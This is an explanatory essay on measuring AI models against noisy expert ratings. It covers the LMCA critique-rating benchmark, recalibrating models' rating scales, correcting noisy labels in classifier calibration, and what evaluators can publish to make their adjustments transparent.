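The experts disagreed more about the separate ratings for strength and centrality. Their ratings of the critique's strength ran from 0.55 to 0.94, and the expert who rated strength highest gave one of the lowest ratings for centrality. It is often unclear whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one, so Cooper and colleagues multiply strength by centrality before comparing models with experts. For this critique, the products range only from 0.21 to 0.34. Multiplying removes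 disagreement about how to fill in the form while keeping most of the disagreement about the critique's quality.

The current version of the dataset is a benchmark called LMCA, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The benchmark's creators estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) that even an ideal model would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

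If the noise is random, a ceiling of 85 means about 28% of the variation in the ratings is noise, since 0.85² is 0.72. Averaging two independent ratings of that quality for every critique would halve the noise and raise the ceiling to about 92. An unchanged model's score would probably rise too.

Something similar happened with 52 critiques that several experts rated and then discussed for seven or eight hours. GPT-5's average error was 0.206 against one expert's first ratings and 0.169 against the final average of all the experts. Cooper and colleagues report that discussion resolved most of the large disagreements, many of which came from reading a text differently. Three remained large, including one about how compelling a thought experiment was. So the "noise" is partly real disagreement, though apparently not much among these experts. A more varied group might disagree more. Also, one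 expert rated nearly all of LMCA's critiques, so LMCA largely measures agreement with that person.

### Recalibrating the model instead of the graders

A model can judge arguments well but use the scale differently from the experts. Suppose every expert rating were 0 or 1 and a model agreed with 80% of them. Its mean squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it expressed the same verdicts as 0.17 or 0.83.

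In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error on the overall ratings than someone who gave every critique the dataset's average of slightly over 0.3. This doesn't mean that the others couldn't tell good critiques from bad ones. Even if a model's ratings have the same average and spread as the experts', its squared error is

2 × (1 − correlation) × variance of the experts' ratings

Predicting the average for every critique gives a mean squared error equal to the variance, so the model does better than this only if its correlation with the experts is above 0.5.

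Cooper and colleagues suggest recalibrating models so that the distribution of their ratings resembles that of the experts. They aren't very interested in whether a model's ratings average about 0.3, as the ratings in this dataset do, or 0.6. Recalibration removes that difference without changing the experts' judgments. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should fit the correction on separate items and offer it to every model.

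Two models from 2025 rank differently depending on the metric. Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than GPT-5 nano in ordering critiques of the same position, with a loss of 0.118 against 0.152. GPT-5 nano did better on a measure based on absolute differences, with 0.312 against 0.375. One likely reason is that the models use the scale differently, although the second measure also includes ratings of clarity, correctness and other qualities.

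The ordering measure isn't completely unaffected by adjustments either. It weights each mistake by the gap between the experts' ratings, so reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02. Extremizing those ratings by a factor of 3 would raise the penalty to about 0.05. LMCA's Pearson correlation ignores differences in average and spread, so a model's ratings don't need recalibrating to correct for those. But correlation isn't enough if the evaluator wants a model's 0.9 to mean the same thing as an expert's 0.9.

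### When the choice of labels reverses the verdict

An evaluator can also misjudge whether recalibration helped an AI system. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, October 2026) examines what happens when an evaluator recalibrates a classifier using human labels that contain errors.

Suppose a grader says yes to 80% of the items whose true answer is yes and to 10% of those whose true answer is no. A classifier gives each item in a group a 90% probability of being a yes, and the true answer is yes for 90% of them. The grader will say yes to only 73% of the group, so recalibrating the classifier's probabilities to the grader's labels would lower a correct 90% to 73%. Averaging more labels from graders with the same error rates would still give 73%.

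If the error rates are known, the evaluator can replace each label with

(label − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

where the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the example, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes −0.14. Neither is a possible probability, but they average 0.90 over the group. They are noisy reference values with the right mean.

When both kinds of error are equally common, this is the formula Gordon and colleagues used to correct vote shares for graders' inconsistency. Their correction preserves disagreement between people, while Hanada and Futami correct toward a single true answer. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes surrogate scoring rules, a similar approach to scoring forecasters that estimates the error rates of a noisy reference value and then removes the bias they cause.

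Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four datasets, including income and credit records, with simulated graders. They recalibrated classifiers in three ways and measured the results against the true labels. Recalibrating with uncorrected labels made calibration worse in 11 of the 12 cases, while corrected labels improved it in 11. On the income data, the simplest recalibration method raised the ECE from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points with uncorrected labels and lowered it to 0.8 with corrected ones. The test favored the correction because the simulated graders made the kind of errors it assumes.

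Hanada and Futami then used photos of animals and vehicles that three people had labeled. Recalibrating the classifier to the people's votes brought it closer to those votes but further from the photos' original labels. Recalibrating it to the corrected votes did the opposite. An evaluator who had only the votes and took them as the truth would have preferred the version that was worse by the original labels. Hanada and Futami's own measure also uses only the votes, but it favored the version that was better by the original labels. They did not verify that people's errors met the method's assumptions, and real graders may find the same photos confusing.

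### What an evaluator should publish

Readers need to be able to undo an adjustment to check how much it changes the AI system's score. The evaluator should therefore publish each grader's original judgments separately from any revised ones, with a code in place of the grader's name. Cooper and colleagues keep the original ratings when an expert changes their mind after a discussion.

The evaluator should also publish the fitted correction. For a recalibration curve, that includes the slope and intercept, the number of gold items and how the evaluator chose those items. For extremizing, it includes the factor, the pivot and the data used to set them. Saying whether the evaluator chose the correction before seeing the AI systems' scores also helps, because a different choice can often change which system scores highest.

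Finally, the evaluator should report every system's score under both the original and the adjusted reference values. If the ranking changes, they can also give the adjustment factor at which it changes. On the first item above, system A beats system B only if the factor is below 2.2. For a full evaluation, the evaluator can calculate the totals for a range of factors and report where the top-scoring system changes.

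Reporting the score of a simple strategy can also help readers interpret the results. Dominus calculated that someone who copied the market prices shown to ForecastBench's participants would have had an index of about 71 in August, so a system that scored 71 had added nothing to the prices it was given. In an evaluation of toxicity ratings, the equivalent might be a system that gives every comment the average rating.

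Publishing everything can expose the answers to future models. LMCA's data, for instance, are available only on request. An evaluator who can't release the individual judgments can still publish the correction and the scores with and without it, and can let an outside researcher check the judgments.
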